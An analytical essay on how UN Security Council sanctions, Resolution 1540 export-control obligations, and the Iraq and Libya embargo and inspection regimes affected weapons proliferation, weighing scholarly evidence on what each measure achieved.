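The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate in the mid-1970s, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Miller uses 1976 as his dividing line, so a decline in new programmes after that year could reflect American laws, the treaty, the exporters' agreement or all three. Miller did check whether treaty membership explained his result, and the pattern held. Fuhrmann replies that the treaty may have changed the rules for everyone, including states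 that had not joined. Adding a variable for the years after 1970 might not separate the treaty's effect, because those years overlap so much with the years after 1976. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, makes a similar point about the suppliers, though she adds that by some accounts their group had little effect until the 1990s. These objections don't refute Miller's claim that dependence and a credible threat lower the likelihood of a programme, all else being equal, since he doesn't claim they are the only causes, but the size of the effect remains open.

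Jayita Sarkar questions whether the threat was as consistent as Miller supposes. President Carter used waivers to keep nuclear fuel flowing to India after Congress tightened the law in 1978. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington gave Pakistan military aid while overlooking its weapons programme. In the book, Miller attributes the Pakistani exception to the needs of the war against the Soviet Union, not to a lack of commitment to non-proliferation. In his roundtable response, he adds that the laws and the suppliers' group of the 1970s still constrain American administrations. Miller may be right on both points, but other governments were watching and could have learned that a sufficiently useful ally might escape punishment.

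Macdonald also notes that the case studies often infer what a government believed from what it did. Taiwan may have found the early American threats credible and carried on anyway, because it expected the United States to abandon it regardless or hoped to keep the work secret. Miller draws on extensive archives for the American side but has much less evidence of what foreign leaders thought.

Andrew Coe's objection that Miller neglects the Soviet Union matters most for the United Nations. Coe argues that if Washington had let its friends build bombs, Moscow would have let its own friends do the same, and both would have lost influence. So the two rivals had reason to restrain everyone's allies together. Miller answers that the history doesn't fit this account, because China's 1964 test, rather than American worries about France's bomb, produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even if Miller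 is right about why American policy changed, some of the restraint he attributes to American threats could still have depended on Soviet cooperation.

### What a Council decision adds to a strong state's threat

Miller's findings do not transfer directly to Security Council orders. He studies American threats to cut aid or trade, or to withdraw protection. The Council gives no aid and stations no troops as part of an alliance, so it cannot threaten to withdraw either. His statistical sample also ends in 2000, six years before the first of the consortium's non-proliferation episodes.

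A Council decision can, however, hurt states that the United States cannot hurt much alone. Macdonald notes that Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya all depended little on the United States, which helps explain why unilateral American sanctions had less effect on them. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that sanctions succeed almost half the time when trade between the two sides exceeds 10 per cent of the target's GDP, compared with a third of the time overall. Suppose a country's trade with the United States is worth 1 per cent of its GDP and its trade with all UN members is worth 25 per cent. An American embargo would barely affect it, but a full UN embargo would threaten trade worth a quarter of its GDP.

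A ban limited to nuclear and missile parts affects only a tiny share of that trade, so it would not bring the same pressure. Its value would be in cutting off other suppliers. If German, Chinese and Malaysian firms all sell a suitable pump, an American ban only moves the order elsewhere. A Council ban obliges all those governments to block the sale, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk add that a universal body's sanctions have more legitimacy than one state's foreign policy. Eckert's testimony also notes that the Council has twice extended sanctions to a neighbouring state, Liberia and Eritrea, for helping a target. This step is rare but apparently very effective, and no government can take it in the UN's name.

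The threat of Council sanctions is less certain than the threat under the American laws, though, because the Council has to agree on each case after the fact and any permanent member can veto the decision. A government protected by a permanent member may reasonably expect no sanctions at all. Biersteker and van Bergeijk observe that targets that see disagreement among the states imposing sanctions tend to wait them out or try to divide them further.

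They also find that threats generally work better than sanctions themselves, because by the time sanctions are imposed, both sides have misjudged each other. They cite reports that fear of international sanctions helped persuade Yemen's president to step down in 2012 and South Sudan's to sign a peace agreement in 2015. But they also note that sanctions hurt most when the target did not expect them, because a warning gives it time to stockpile. For weapons technology, a warning may stop a hesitant government from starting a programme, but it gives a determined one several months to buy specialised steel, pumps and machine tools before the sanctions begin.

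Coe's argument about the Soviet Union suggests that the Security Council will probably adopt a binding restriction only if the great powers already want to restrain their allies. The resolution would then record their agreement and make it a duty for everyone else. Researchers might therefore attribute to the resolution some of the effect of the agreement that made it possible.

### Sanctions that nobody lifts

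In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller warns that for the threat of sanctions to work, a state must also believe it can avoid them by giving up its nuclear ambitions. If the sanctions will stay whatever the state does, it has no reason to comply, however painful they are. Coe makes a matching point about rewards in his review, arguing that France and Pakistan did not respond to American inducements because both expected to receive them anyway.

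Most of Miller's examples concern what happened to governments after they made concessions. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions remained, and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Miller also cites the American decisions to abandon the 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea and, in 2018, the one with Iran. He argues that American delays in easing sanctions came before North Korea's secret enrichment work.

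His conclusion is plausible, but it rests on different evidence from the deterrence finding. Most of these events happened after 2000, outside the statistical sample in his 2014 article, so that analysis cannot show whether the threat has since weakened. A leader who studies Libya may also draw a different lesson, and worry less about sanctions that never end than about being invaded or overthrown without a bomb.

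Biersteker and van Bergeijk credit the promise to suspend the Council's sanctions on Libya with a diplomatic breakthrough in the 1990s. They suggest that sanctions that have failed as a punishment can still be useful later, because lifting them can be offered as an incentive. Delay makes this harder. About 40 per cent of successful attempts to change behaviour came in the first year, while more than 60 per cent of the failures had lasted over three years. Part of that difference arises because successful sanctions usually end and failed ones continue, but Biersteker and van Bergeijk also point out that economies adapt to sanctions.

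Eckert finds that the Council has trouble ending sanctions, and that vague criteria and shifting demands prolong them. Unless a resolution contains an end date or a special procedure, the Council has to vote to lift its sanctions, and a permanent member can veto that even if the target has satisfied the other fourteen members. Even if the Council lifts its measures, national sanctions can continue, so the change may make little difference to a country still cut off from American banks.

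Miller's remedies deal with the American part of this problem. He wants Congress to have a say in nuclear agreements, perhaps through the power to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, so that later politicians are less tempted to undo them. He also proposes prompt and useful sanctions relief, with export credits and clear legal advice for companies that want to resume trade. He suggests putting non-proliferation ahead of other disputes, which may mean lifting some sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons. That would make the offer more believable, but Washington would have to give up some of its pressure over those other disputes.

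## Did Resolution 1540 lead states to control their exports?

Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, requires every UN member to have laws and border controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Unlike the sanctions on North Korea and Iran, it doesn't target a single country or set conditions for ending. More states report such laws now than when the Council's committee first counted them in 2006. It is much less clear how many states passed them because of the resolution, or how many shipments the laws have stopped.

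### What every state must do

The main treaties on these weapons mostly regulate what states do. After the September 2001 attacks, governments worried about terrorists as buyers, and in 2003 the exposure of a private supply network led by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan showed that sellers could be private too. As Ahlström explains in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, amending the treaties would have meant long and uncertain negotiations. The voluntary supplier groups could change their guidelines quickly but had few members. A Council decision bound every state at once, including those that had stayed out of one or more of the treaties, as the Stimson Center's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Part II* points out.

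Paragraph 1 forbids states from helping non-state actors obtain these weapons or the means of delivering them. Paragraph 2 requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, transporting or using them, or from assisting or financing such activities. A non-state actor is any person or organisation acting without a state's lawful authority, including dealers seeking profit as well as terrorist groups.

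Paragraph 3 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* is broader and covers more than dealings with non-state actors. It requires states to account for and guard sensitive materials, police their borders and control exports. The export controls must cover transit, re-export and trans-shipment (moving cargo from one ship to another on the way), as well as the financing and transport behind a sale. States must also check end users and set penalties for violations. A government that complied fully would have a law it could use to prosecute a dealer in listed missile technology, even if the Council had never sanctioned the buyer's country.

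But the resolution doesn't define "appropriate" or "effective". It covers equipment and technology under "relevant" treaties and arrangements without naming them and, unlike the North Korea resolutions, it prescribes no control list. The drafters also published no record of their negotiations, which lawyers would normally use to interpret unclear wording. Ahlström concludes that each state essentially judges its own laws. A government with one licensing official and a page of controlled chemicals could claim that its controls were appropriate, and so could a government with twenty officials and a thousand controlled items. Arms Control Today's *A Work in Progress* (2014) reports that some governments did set themselves a lower standard in this way soon after the vote.

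The Council said it would monitor implementation closely, but the resolution contains no sanctions for states that fail to comply. The 1540 Committee has the same members as a sanctions committee but puts nobody on a sanctions list. During the negotiations, the United States asked for authority to stop and seize weapons cargoes in transit, and the other members refused. States therefore face even lighter consequences for neglecting their duties than under the country embargoes, although the duties are broader.

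### Fifteen states making law for the rest

Before 2001 the Council had mostly used its Chapter VII powers against specific threats in specific places. Resolution 1373, adopted after the September 2001 attacks, gave all states general duties against terrorism, and Resolution 1540 did the same for weapons. Critics said the Council was legislating. At an open meeting six days before the vote on Resolution 1540, most delegations agreed that the subject was important, but most also had reservations about the procedure. Some objected that the resolution would oblige their parliaments to pass laws without first having their usual constitutional say over an international agreement.

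The legal case for the resolution rests on the wording of the Charter. Article 39 does not require a threat to the peace to be tied to one country, and Article 41's list of measures is open-ended. But the Charter gives the Council only an advisory role in regulating armaments in general, and the International Court of Justice said in 1986 that states are bound only by arms limits they have accepted. That objection is weaker against rules on private dealers and exports than it would be against a cap on states' own arsenals. Ahlström finds nothing in the Charter that puts the resolution clearly beyond the Council's powers. Chatham House notes that states apparently have to treat any Council resolution as valid unless a court decides otherwise.

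Ahlström suggests that a more practical test of whether states accept the Council as a lawmaker is how far they carry out the law. This test matters for any similar Council resolution in the future, including one on AI.

### What the committee can count

The Council asked each state to report within six months on the steps it had taken or meant to take.

| Date | States that had sent a first report |
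|---|---|
| October 2004 (deadline) | 59 of 191 |
| December 2004 | 87 of 191 |
| December 2005 | 124 of 191 |
| April 2006 | 129 of 191 |
| March 2023 | 185 of 193 |
| March 2026 | 185 of 193 |

The early figures come from Ahlström, the 2023 figure from the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023), and the latest from *Non-Proliferation* (2026) in What's In Blue, a bulletin on the Council's work. About 96 per cent of members have now reported, and eight have not. The 2023 briefing also records no first reports in the preceding year, so that number has not changed for at least four years.

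Later updates are voluntary and have become rare. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) counts 539 first and additional reports, or about three per reporting state in two decades. Only two states had sent additional information since March 2024. CISAC, a security institute at Stanford University, had warned in *Enhancing Implementation of U.N. Security Council Resolution 1540* (2007) that "reporting fatigue" might set in.

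The committee's experts turn this material into a matrix for each state, a form that had 389 fields in 2014. They look for laws and other measures that match each part of the resolution and enter an "X" where they find one. According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, the information comes mainly from states' own reports, with other official government information added, and the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance.

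That warning is justified. The United Nations explains in the form's instructions that an "X" does not necessarily mean the state has fully met the obligation, and that a blank means there was too little information. An export law that nobody has ever used can therefore get the same "X" as one that prosecutors use every month. The matrix can also make a state look worse than it is, because an entry may be blank when the government has good controls but never described them.

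The committee's first substantive findings, from April 2006, show what controls states said they had. Ahlström gives these numbers for the 129 states that had reported by then.

| Measure reported | States | Share of the 129 |
|---|---|---|
| Some export controls on weapons-related items | 80 | 62% |
| Legal framework for border controls | 77 | 60% |
| Licensing system | 69 | 53% |
| Penalties in export control law | 69 | 53% |
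| End-use controls | 49 | 38% |
| Controls on intangible transfers, such as sending designs electronically | 38 | 29% |
| Controls on related financial services | 16 | 12% |
| Controls on related transport services | 9 | 7% |

At least eleven states had export controls but reported no penalty for breaking them, and hardly any states controlled the payment and transport that front companies rely on.

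Thompson's *Enduring Challenges of the Strategic Trade Control Regime* describes a survey of the 180 states that had reported by 2014. Ten of them provided for regular public reporting of export violations. The paper puts this at about 9 per cent of the states with trade control laws, which implies that roughly 110 states had such laws. That would be about 30 more than in 2006. But 51 more states had reported by 2014 than by 2006, and some of them may already have had laws in 2006 that the committee didn't know about. The two counts may also define a control law differently.

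Some states still lack export control laws. In March 2026, six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had them, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The committee published its first voluntary technical guide on export controls only in the preceding months, more than two decades after the resolution made such controls compulsory.

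In 2022 the committee completed a comprehensive review of how far states had implemented the resolution, and the Council then extended its mandate to November 2032. In a briefing the following March, the chair described "steady progress" and called full implementation "a long-term task". The chair counted reports, action plans and national contact points, but gave no figure for the share of obligations that states had met. The next review is due by December 2027. What's In Blue reports that in March 2026 the committee had only six of its nine experts and no chair, because Council members were still negotiating who would lead which committee. Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants less oversight of their work and has complained that one member kept them from attending regional meetings.

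### Unable or unwilling?

A blank in a matrix could mean that a government cannot write and administer an export law, or that it sees no reason to. Scholars of treaty compliance have a theory for each case. According to the managerial theory, states fall short because the rules are unclear, they lack money and trained staff, or change takes time. The remedy would then be model laws, training and equipment. According to the enforcement theory, states comply when they expect to gain more than they lose, taking into account outside pressure and their own security interests. Training would then achieve little unless the incentives also changed.

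A doctoral dissertation at George Mason University, *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), tested both theories with data on all UN members from 2006 to 2015. States had implemented fewer than half of the obligations as the committee defines them. Implementation rose with economic capacity and foreign aid, as the managerial theory predicts. It was also associated with political will and security interests, which fit the enforcement theory better. Implementation was higher, too, among states that belonged to a supplier group, were members of non-proliferation treaties, or had a weapons-relevant industry or a transit hub.

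The dissertation concludes, probably rightly, that both theories have support, but several of its variables can't distinguish between them. Foreign aid can pay for cargo scanners, but a donor can also threaten to withdraw it. A transit hub usually has a more capable customs service than a country with little trade, but it also has more to lose if its partners stop trusting its ports.

According to Thompson, the United Arab Emirates went from no trade controls to one of the most robust systems in its region in under ten years. It did so mainly because it stood to lose business from Western states, and hardly out of concern about proliferation. Citing *Complying by Denying*, a 2011 article by Douglas Stinnett and co-authors, Thompson adds that the Emirates also had the administrative and economic capacity for reform, which most states without controls lacked. He thinks such a system only drains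 scarce resources in a country that makes no sensitive goods and has no large port.

The committee's matchmaking service passes states' requests for help to governments and organisations that offer it. If lack of capacity were the main obstacle, one might expect many requests, but the service received no new ones in 2022 and listed only 33, from 24 states, in June 2025. This is slight evidence that the main obstacle is weak incentives, though a ministry too short of staff to draft an export law may also be too short of staff to ask for help, and governments can arrange training directly with one another.

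Conroy (2016), in *Keeping Up with the Neighbors*, a research report for the US Air War College, tested another explanation, that states which respect the law at home also respect it abroad. He measured the rule of law by how much people trust contracts with banks, using the formula (M2 − M1) / M2. M1 is cash and other money available on demand, and M2 adds savings deposits and similar holdings, so the formula gives the share of money kept in those deposits and holdings. He compared these scores with the Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) index of nuclear security for 2012 and 2014.

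States with a stronger rule of law scored higher on the general index, but Conroy found no such relationship for Resolution 1540 itself. This may be because NTI's score for the resolution partly measures whether a state has filed its reports, which a government can do without good courts. This is another sign that formal implementation may be a poor measure of enforcement.

Both Conroy and the dissertation found a strong regional pattern, in which states did better when their neighbours did. Governments may copy each other, or worry about losing trade to ports that Western companies trust more. But neighbours may also be following the same regional law. For example, in 2009 the European Union adopted one regulation on the export, brokering and transit of dual-use items, and that single decision could add new matrix entries for 27 countries.

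### Would the laws have come anyway?

Other export controls, like the EU regulation, are hard to attribute to the resolution. In 2006 the committee found full export controls mainly among members of the supplier groups, which had agreed on common controls before the resolution. Several governments told the committee that their existing export laws already met paragraph 2. The committee disagreed, because an export law doesn't by itself forbid someone to build a weapon at home, but their answer means that a law in the records may be older than the resolution. The US State Department also runs a programme to improve other countries' export controls, and could have pressed for new laws even without the resolution.

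The dissertation argues that the resolution appears to have had an effect, because the states that matter most for proliferation have higher implementation rates than the rest. Its abstract says that "we are indeed safer now" than in 2004. The higher rates don't establish either claim, because they compare groups of states, and states with nuclear materials, large chemical industries or busy ports already had reasons to adopt controls before the resolution. The data also begin in 2006, two years after the resolution, so they include no earlier baseline. The higher rates are still good news, because a gap in controls is worse in a country that makes centrifuge parts than in one with no such industry.

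Duties that no treaty had already imposed are a somewhat better test of the resolution's effect. In 2006 the committee found the most promising laws on chemical weapons, where the Chemical Weapons Convention already required national legislation and its organisation was helping states to pass it. Only 36 states had laws that prohibited non-state actors from acquiring missiles and other means of delivery, and controls on financing and transport were rarer still. Two years after the vote, states had therefore done most where a treaty already required laws, though they had had little time to pass new ones. If controls on financing and transport later spread quickly among states outside both the EU and the supplier groups, that would be much better evidence that the resolution itself made a difference.

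### From a statute to a stopped shipment

Even a law that clearly resulted from the resolution slows proliferation only if it changes what dealers can ship. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing licence refusals, seizures and prosecutions before and after states adopted their laws, and by checking whether they also changed in states that adopted none. The US Justice Department publishes summaries of major export cases, and Estonia has published a yearly total (43 offences in one report), but Thompson found few comprehensive records elsewhere. He points out that a government that pays to collect these figures may only make itself look ineffective or corrupt.

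Even accurate seizure figures from one country could overstate how much its law reduces illegal trade. Suppose dealers send 100 illegal orders a year through two neighbouring ports, 50 through each. One country passes a law and seizes 30 of its 50. If 25 of those dealers send replacements through the other port, the total getting through falls only from 100 to 95, even though the first country reports 30 seizures. Such rerouting is a realistic worry in Southeast Asia, which has heavy sea traffic and where five ASEAN members still lacked export control laws in March 2026.

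The matrices can also omit restrictions that don't depend on the exporting state's own law. The logistics company DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, told UN officials in March 2026 that it screens shipments and customers against UN, American and European sanctions lists. DHL may therefore refuse a dealer's parcel even in a state with no export law. Its fear of American and European penalties would explain that refusal at least as much as Resolution 1540 would.

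## What did inspection and interception add in Iraq and Libya?

In Iraq, the Security Council could supplement other countries' export laws with interception and inspection. Navies searched ships bound for Iraq from 1990, and from 1991 inspectors inside the country could destroy whatever the embargo had failed to keep out. When the United States invaded in March 2003, Iraq had no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. But bombing, inspections and the embargo had overlapped for twelve years, so it is hard to say which of them was responsible. Libya faced a much narrower embargo over a different dispute, and it bought centrifuge technology anyway.

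### Warships, inspectors and import checks

Resolution 661 banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Resolution 665 then let navies enforce the ban at sea. Lopez and Cortright (2004) report that a multinational force searched more than 12,000 vessels in the northern Persian Gulf over ten years, or about three a day. The Council never gave navies a comparable power over North Korean cargo, which they can inspect on the high seas only with the flag state's consent.

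After the Gulf War, the Council used the embargo to make Iraq disarm. Resolution 687, of April 1991, ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA inspected nuclear sites, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the rest. The Council would lift the embargo only when it agreed that Iraq had met the disarmament demands.

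Later resolutions strengthened the inspectors' powers. Resolution 707 gave the IAEA access to any site, record or vehicle, and Resolution 715 imposed long-term monitoring with cameras, chemical and radiation sensors, aerial surveillance and unannounced visits. Kittrie (2007) points out in *Averting Catastrophe* that these powers went far beyond the IAEA's ordinary inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq refused the monitoring until November 1993.

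From December 1996 the Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil and buy civilian goods, with the money held in a UN-controlled account. As a further check, governments on the sanctions committee could examine import contracts before Iraq received the goods. American specialists looked for possible weapons uses, and MEMRI (2005), a Washington research institute, reports that hundreds of contracts for suspected dual-use goods were put on hold. In May 2002 the Council relaxed the limits on civilian imports and set up a separate system for monitoring dual-use items.

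### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the US government sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. The group's main findings, in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), differ a good deal by type of weapon.

| Programme | What the group found | Capacity to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Ended in 1991; no concerted effort to restart it | Decayed steadily after 1991 |
| Chemical | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of new production | Mustard gas probably within three to six months; nerve agent within two years if Iraq could import the ingredients |
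| Biological | Iraq abandoned the programme in late 1995 | An elementary programme within weeks or months |
| Missiles | Iraq was producing short-range missiles and had designs for ranges of 400 to 1,000 km | Development already under way, with imported parts |

The nuclear programme declined the most. Richard Butler, a former head of UNSCOM quoted by Kittrie, thought Iraq had been six months from a nuclear weapon in early 1991. The Survey Group, led by Charles Duelfer when it reported, found that Iraq's ability to restart the programme and its scientists' expertise both decayed over the next twelve years. A restart would therefore probably have taken longer in 2003 than in 1992.

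The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons once the sanctions ended. Senior Iraqis told the investigators they assumed he would restart the nuclear programme. But the group found no written plan, and many of its witnesses were prisoners who feared prosecution and had reason to shift blame onto Saddam. The evidence that Iraq had no nuclear programme is therefore much stronger than the evidence of what it would have done without sanctions.

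### How money and missile parts got through

Iraq raised billions of dollars outside the UN's control. The Survey Group estimates the total for 1990 to 2003 at $10.9 billion in its chapter *Regime Finance and Procurement*, although its summary gives "more than $11 billion". An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, put it at $12.8 billion.

Most of this money had little to do with secret payments under the Oil-for-Food Programme. The Volcker inquiry's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) attributes about $1.8 billion to the programme, made up of $1.02 billion in bogus after-sales service fees, $530 million in transport fees and $229 million in oil surcharges. Illicit payments affected the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that sold goods to Iraq, though the inquiry warns that some of those companies may not have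 known about the payments.

Iraq's largest source of illicit income was open trade with other governments. The Survey Group attributes more than $7.5 billion to trade agreements with Jordan, Syria, Turkey and Egypt, and only $990 million to cash sales and smuggling of oil. Naval patrols could do little about oil that left by truck or pipeline with a neighbour's approval. Governments' unwillingness to act was a bigger problem than detection. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) says that disagreements among member states led them to tolerate large-scale smuggling. Democracy Now! (2005) reported that a US Senate investigation found the Bush administration knew about the oil trade through Jordan and Turkey and did nothing to stop it.

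Iraq spent some of the money on banned goods. It bought missile guidance systems abroad and imported at least 380 engines for surface-to-air missiles from Poland and possibly Russia or Belarus. It used such engines in a new ballistic missile, the Al Samud II. The budget of the commission that ran its arms industry rose from $7.8 million in 1996 to $500 million in 2003. Iraq's buying network also brought in dual-use laboratory equipment and chemicals, but the Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq used the network to import the ingredients of chemical weapons in bulk.

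### The case that containment worked

Lopez and Cortright argue that sanctions and inspections together destroyed Iraq's capacity to make weapons of mass destruction and kept Saddam from rebuilding it.

The sanctions gave Iraq a reason to admit inspectors. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said they "were what sustained my operation almost for the whole time". In 1995 he and Duelfer, then his deputy, warned Iraqi officials that the sanctions would last longer unless Iraq disclosed its past work on the nerve agent VX.

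It also cut the government's income. Lopez and Cortright cite US estimates that Iraqi military spending fell from over $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. Illicit income was small by comparison, and much of it went on the army, the security services, palaces and bribes. But their claim that almost no money was left for developing banned weapons, made before the Survey Group reported, is hard to reconcile with the arms commission's growing budget and the missile work.

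Finally, the embargo stopped particular goods. In August 1995 Israeli intelligence told American officials that 115 missile gyroscopes were passing through Jordan, and a CIA team intercepted them. A month later UNSCOM recovered another shipment from the Tigris, where Iraqi officials had dumped it. Lopez and Cortright add a list of foiled purchases of equipment with possible nuclear uses, including a magnet production line and a filament-winding machine. The list comes from the British government's dossier of September 2002, which was badly wrong about the weapons Iraq already had, so it is weaker evidence than the gyroscope seizures.

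### War damage, air strikes and human cost

The 1991 war did much of the damage to Iraq's weapons programmes. Allied aircraft bombed nearly all of the country's key nuclear facilities, and the Survey Group says the war crippled the chemical weapons programme. The Carnegie Endowment's *Guide to Key Findings* credits the end of large-scale chemical weapons production to the 1991 war, the air strikes of December 1998, the inspections and the sanctions, without estimating how much each contributed.

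But bombing explains only part of Iraq's disarmament. The inspectors who arrived in 1991 found an extensive nuclear programme that Iraq had hidden for more than a decade, and they destroyed its remaining facilities. UNSCOM also disposed of 480,000 litres of chemical agent that had survived the war. War damage and inspections explain the loss of equipment better than the embargo does, but the embargo helps to explain why Iraq did not replace it over the next twelve years. Duelfer told the US Senate that the nuclear programme had decayed as a result of the sanctions and the other UN restrictions.

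The embargo also greatly harmed Iraqi civilians. According to the Survey Group, output per person fell from $2,304 in 1989 to $495 in 1995. Lopez and Cortright accept that sanctions and war damage together contributed to hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths among children. Such figures are disputed. Rubin's *Sanctions on Iraq* traces the often repeated total of one million deaths to the Iraqi government. Kittrie blames the regime for most of the suffering after 1996, when Iraq could again pay for food and medicine with oil.

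Cortright and Lopez had themselves called for an end to the embargo in *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq* (1999), writing that it had already achieved what it could and that its harms far outweighed the current gains. Their later article does not really contradict this, because a policy can contain a weapons programme and still do too much harm. But Iraq is a poor model for a technology ban, since much of the pressure came from impoverishing a whole country.

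Critics also doubted that the system could last. Duelfer said the sanctions "were in free fall" by 2001 (Los Angeles Times, 2004). Lopez and Cortright reply that the reform of May 2002 ended the dispute over civilian goods and restored agreement in the Council. The invasion came ten months later, so we don't know whether the agreement would have lasted. The reform had not closed the reopened oil pipeline to Syria, which Lopez and Cortright wanted controlled or shut.

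### Embargo or inspectors?

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002, but the embargo continued throughout. This gap offers the best chance to separate the effect of inspections from that of the embargo.

| Period | UN embargo | Inspectors | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 1990 | No | Ordinary IAEA inspections of declared sites | Iraq built a secret nuclear programme |
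| 1991 to December 1998 | Yes | Yes, with special powers | Inspectors dismantled most of the banned programmes; Iraq concealed what it could |
| December 1998 to November 2002 | Yes, with growing leaks | No | Missile work and illicit imports grew; no nuclear restart |
| November 2002 to March 2003 | Yes | Yes | Inspectors found the Al Samud II over the range limit and began destroying it |

Iraq's missile work grew after the inspectors left in 1998, which suggests that they had held it back. Its rising illicit income may also explain the growth, and the Survey Group dates the start of Iraq's military rebuilding to 1997, when the inspectors were still there. Iraq did not restart its nuclear program after they left, which suggests that the embargo could restrain it without inspectors for at least four years, although the inspectors had already removed the equipment a restart would have needed.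 Iraq never had inspectors with special powers without an embargo, so we can't observe what they could have achieved alone.

Between 1992 and 1994, with the embargo in force and inspectors in the country, Iraq greatly expanded its biological weapons plant at Al Hakam. The import ban could not prevent this because Iraq made the fermentors itself. UNSCOM demolished the plant after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in 1995 and confirmed the biological programme's scale. The Survey Group thinks Iraq had already decided to abandon the programme, because the economy was in ruins and discovery would have ended its hopes of getting the sanctions lifted.

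If that is right, inspectors raised the chance that the UN would discover a hidden programme, and the embargo raised the penalty for being discovered. The deterrent was roughly the chance multiplied by the penalty, so it makes little sense to credit each measure with a percentage of it.

### Libya's embargo left out nuclear equipment

The Council imposed sanctions on Libya over terrorism, after the bombings of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 and a French airliner over Niger in 1989. In March 1992, Resolution 748 banned flights to and from Libya, the supply or servicing of aircraft, and arms sales. In November 1993, Resolution 883 froze some Libyan assets abroad and banned some equipment for pumping, transporting and refining oil.

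Kittrie's account of these measures includes no ban on nuclear equipment. A government could perhaps have argued that the arms embargo covered a centrifuge for making bomb material, but the resolutions included no nuclear control list for customs officers to apply. Libya also had no UN weapons inspectors with special powers, and it could still earn money from oil.

Libya spent some of that money on purchases from the A. Q. Khan network. Khan had led Pakistan's work on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the form needed for reactors and bombs. His associates sold the designs and had parts made in workshops in several countries, often shipping them through Dubai. Libya received its first centrifuges from the network in the late 1990s. It ordered thousands of a more advanced type after the Council suspended sanctions in April 1999, but before the Council adopted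 Resolution 1540.

Other suppliers were more careful. Kittrie reports that Libya could not obtain an essential ingredient for one type of chemical weapon. Leading firms also refused to sell it dual-use equipment for biological work, so Libya paid high prices for poor substitutes. These refusals slowed Libya down, but American export restrictions and the firms' own caution may explain them just as well as any UN measure does.

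In October 2003 American and British intelligence traced centrifuge parts to the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship on its way to Libya. The owner agreed to divert it to Italy, where officials unloaded the parts. The Council had lifted its sanctions on Libya on 12 September, so no UN embargo was in force during the most important interception in the Libyan case, which depended on good intelligence and a cooperative shipowner.

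Five months earlier the United States had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members promise to stop weapons cargoes using their existing legal powers. The initiative is voluntary and creates no new right to board foreign ships. American officials often presented the interception of the *BBC China* as the initiative's first great success, though others involved in the policy described it as a separate operation.

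### Why did Libya disarm?

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. By April 2004, American and British experts had dismantled them. Historians and officials have offered at least four explanations for Libya's decision, and the order of events weakens the simplest version of each.

Kittrie cites a World Bank estimate that the UN sanctions cost Libya $18 billion in oil revenue. He credits them with helping to end Libya's support for terrorism, but thinks American sanctions mattered more in its decision to give up its weapons programmes. The Security Council had already lifted its sanctions when Libya announced that decision in December 2003, and had never made nuclear disarmament a condition for lifting them. The United States had kept its own trade embargo and wanted the weapons programmes addressed before lifting it.

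The interception came too late to explain why the talks began. Muammar Gaddafi's son had told British officials in March 2003 that his father was ready for a deal. But during the negotiations Libya kept importing centrifuge parts and claiming that its nuclear work was peaceful. After the seizure, the Americans and British also shared an intercepted conversation between Khan and the head of Libya's nuclear programme with the Libyans. Kittrie argues persuasively that this convinced Libya it could not keep part of the programme secret.

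Supporters of the Iraq war pointed out that Gaddafi's son made his offer just before the invasion, and that Libya made its public announcement six days after American forces captured Saddam. Gaddafi reportedly told the Italian prime minister by telephone that he had seen what happened in Iraq and was afraid. The report is second-hand, but the timing makes it hard to rule out fear as a motive.

Flynt Leverett, who worked on the Middle East at the US National Security Council in 2003, said the main reason Libya agreed was not the war but that American and British diplomats had credibly explained what it would gain. Lopez and Cortright likewise trace the change to negotiations in the 1990s. Kittrie quotes a study by Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock which concludes that force was a factor but probably not the most important one. That seems fair, because diplomacy and the offer of sanctions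 relief can explain why Libya wanted a settlement, while fear may have hurried the decision and the interception made concealment much harder.

### What the comparison can support

Iraq did not rebuild its nuclear programme while it was under an embargo that covered nuclear equipment and was subject to inspectors with special powers. Libya bought centrifuges while it was under UN sanctions that listed no nuclear equipment and came with no such inspectors. This fits the view that a ban works better when it names the technology and inspectors can look for it inside the target country.

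The best-documented interceptions in the two cases, of the gyroscopes in Jordan and the *BBC China*, both began with a tip or other intelligence. The 12,000 ship searches may have deterred smugglers from using the Gulf, but seizure counts can't measure that effect.

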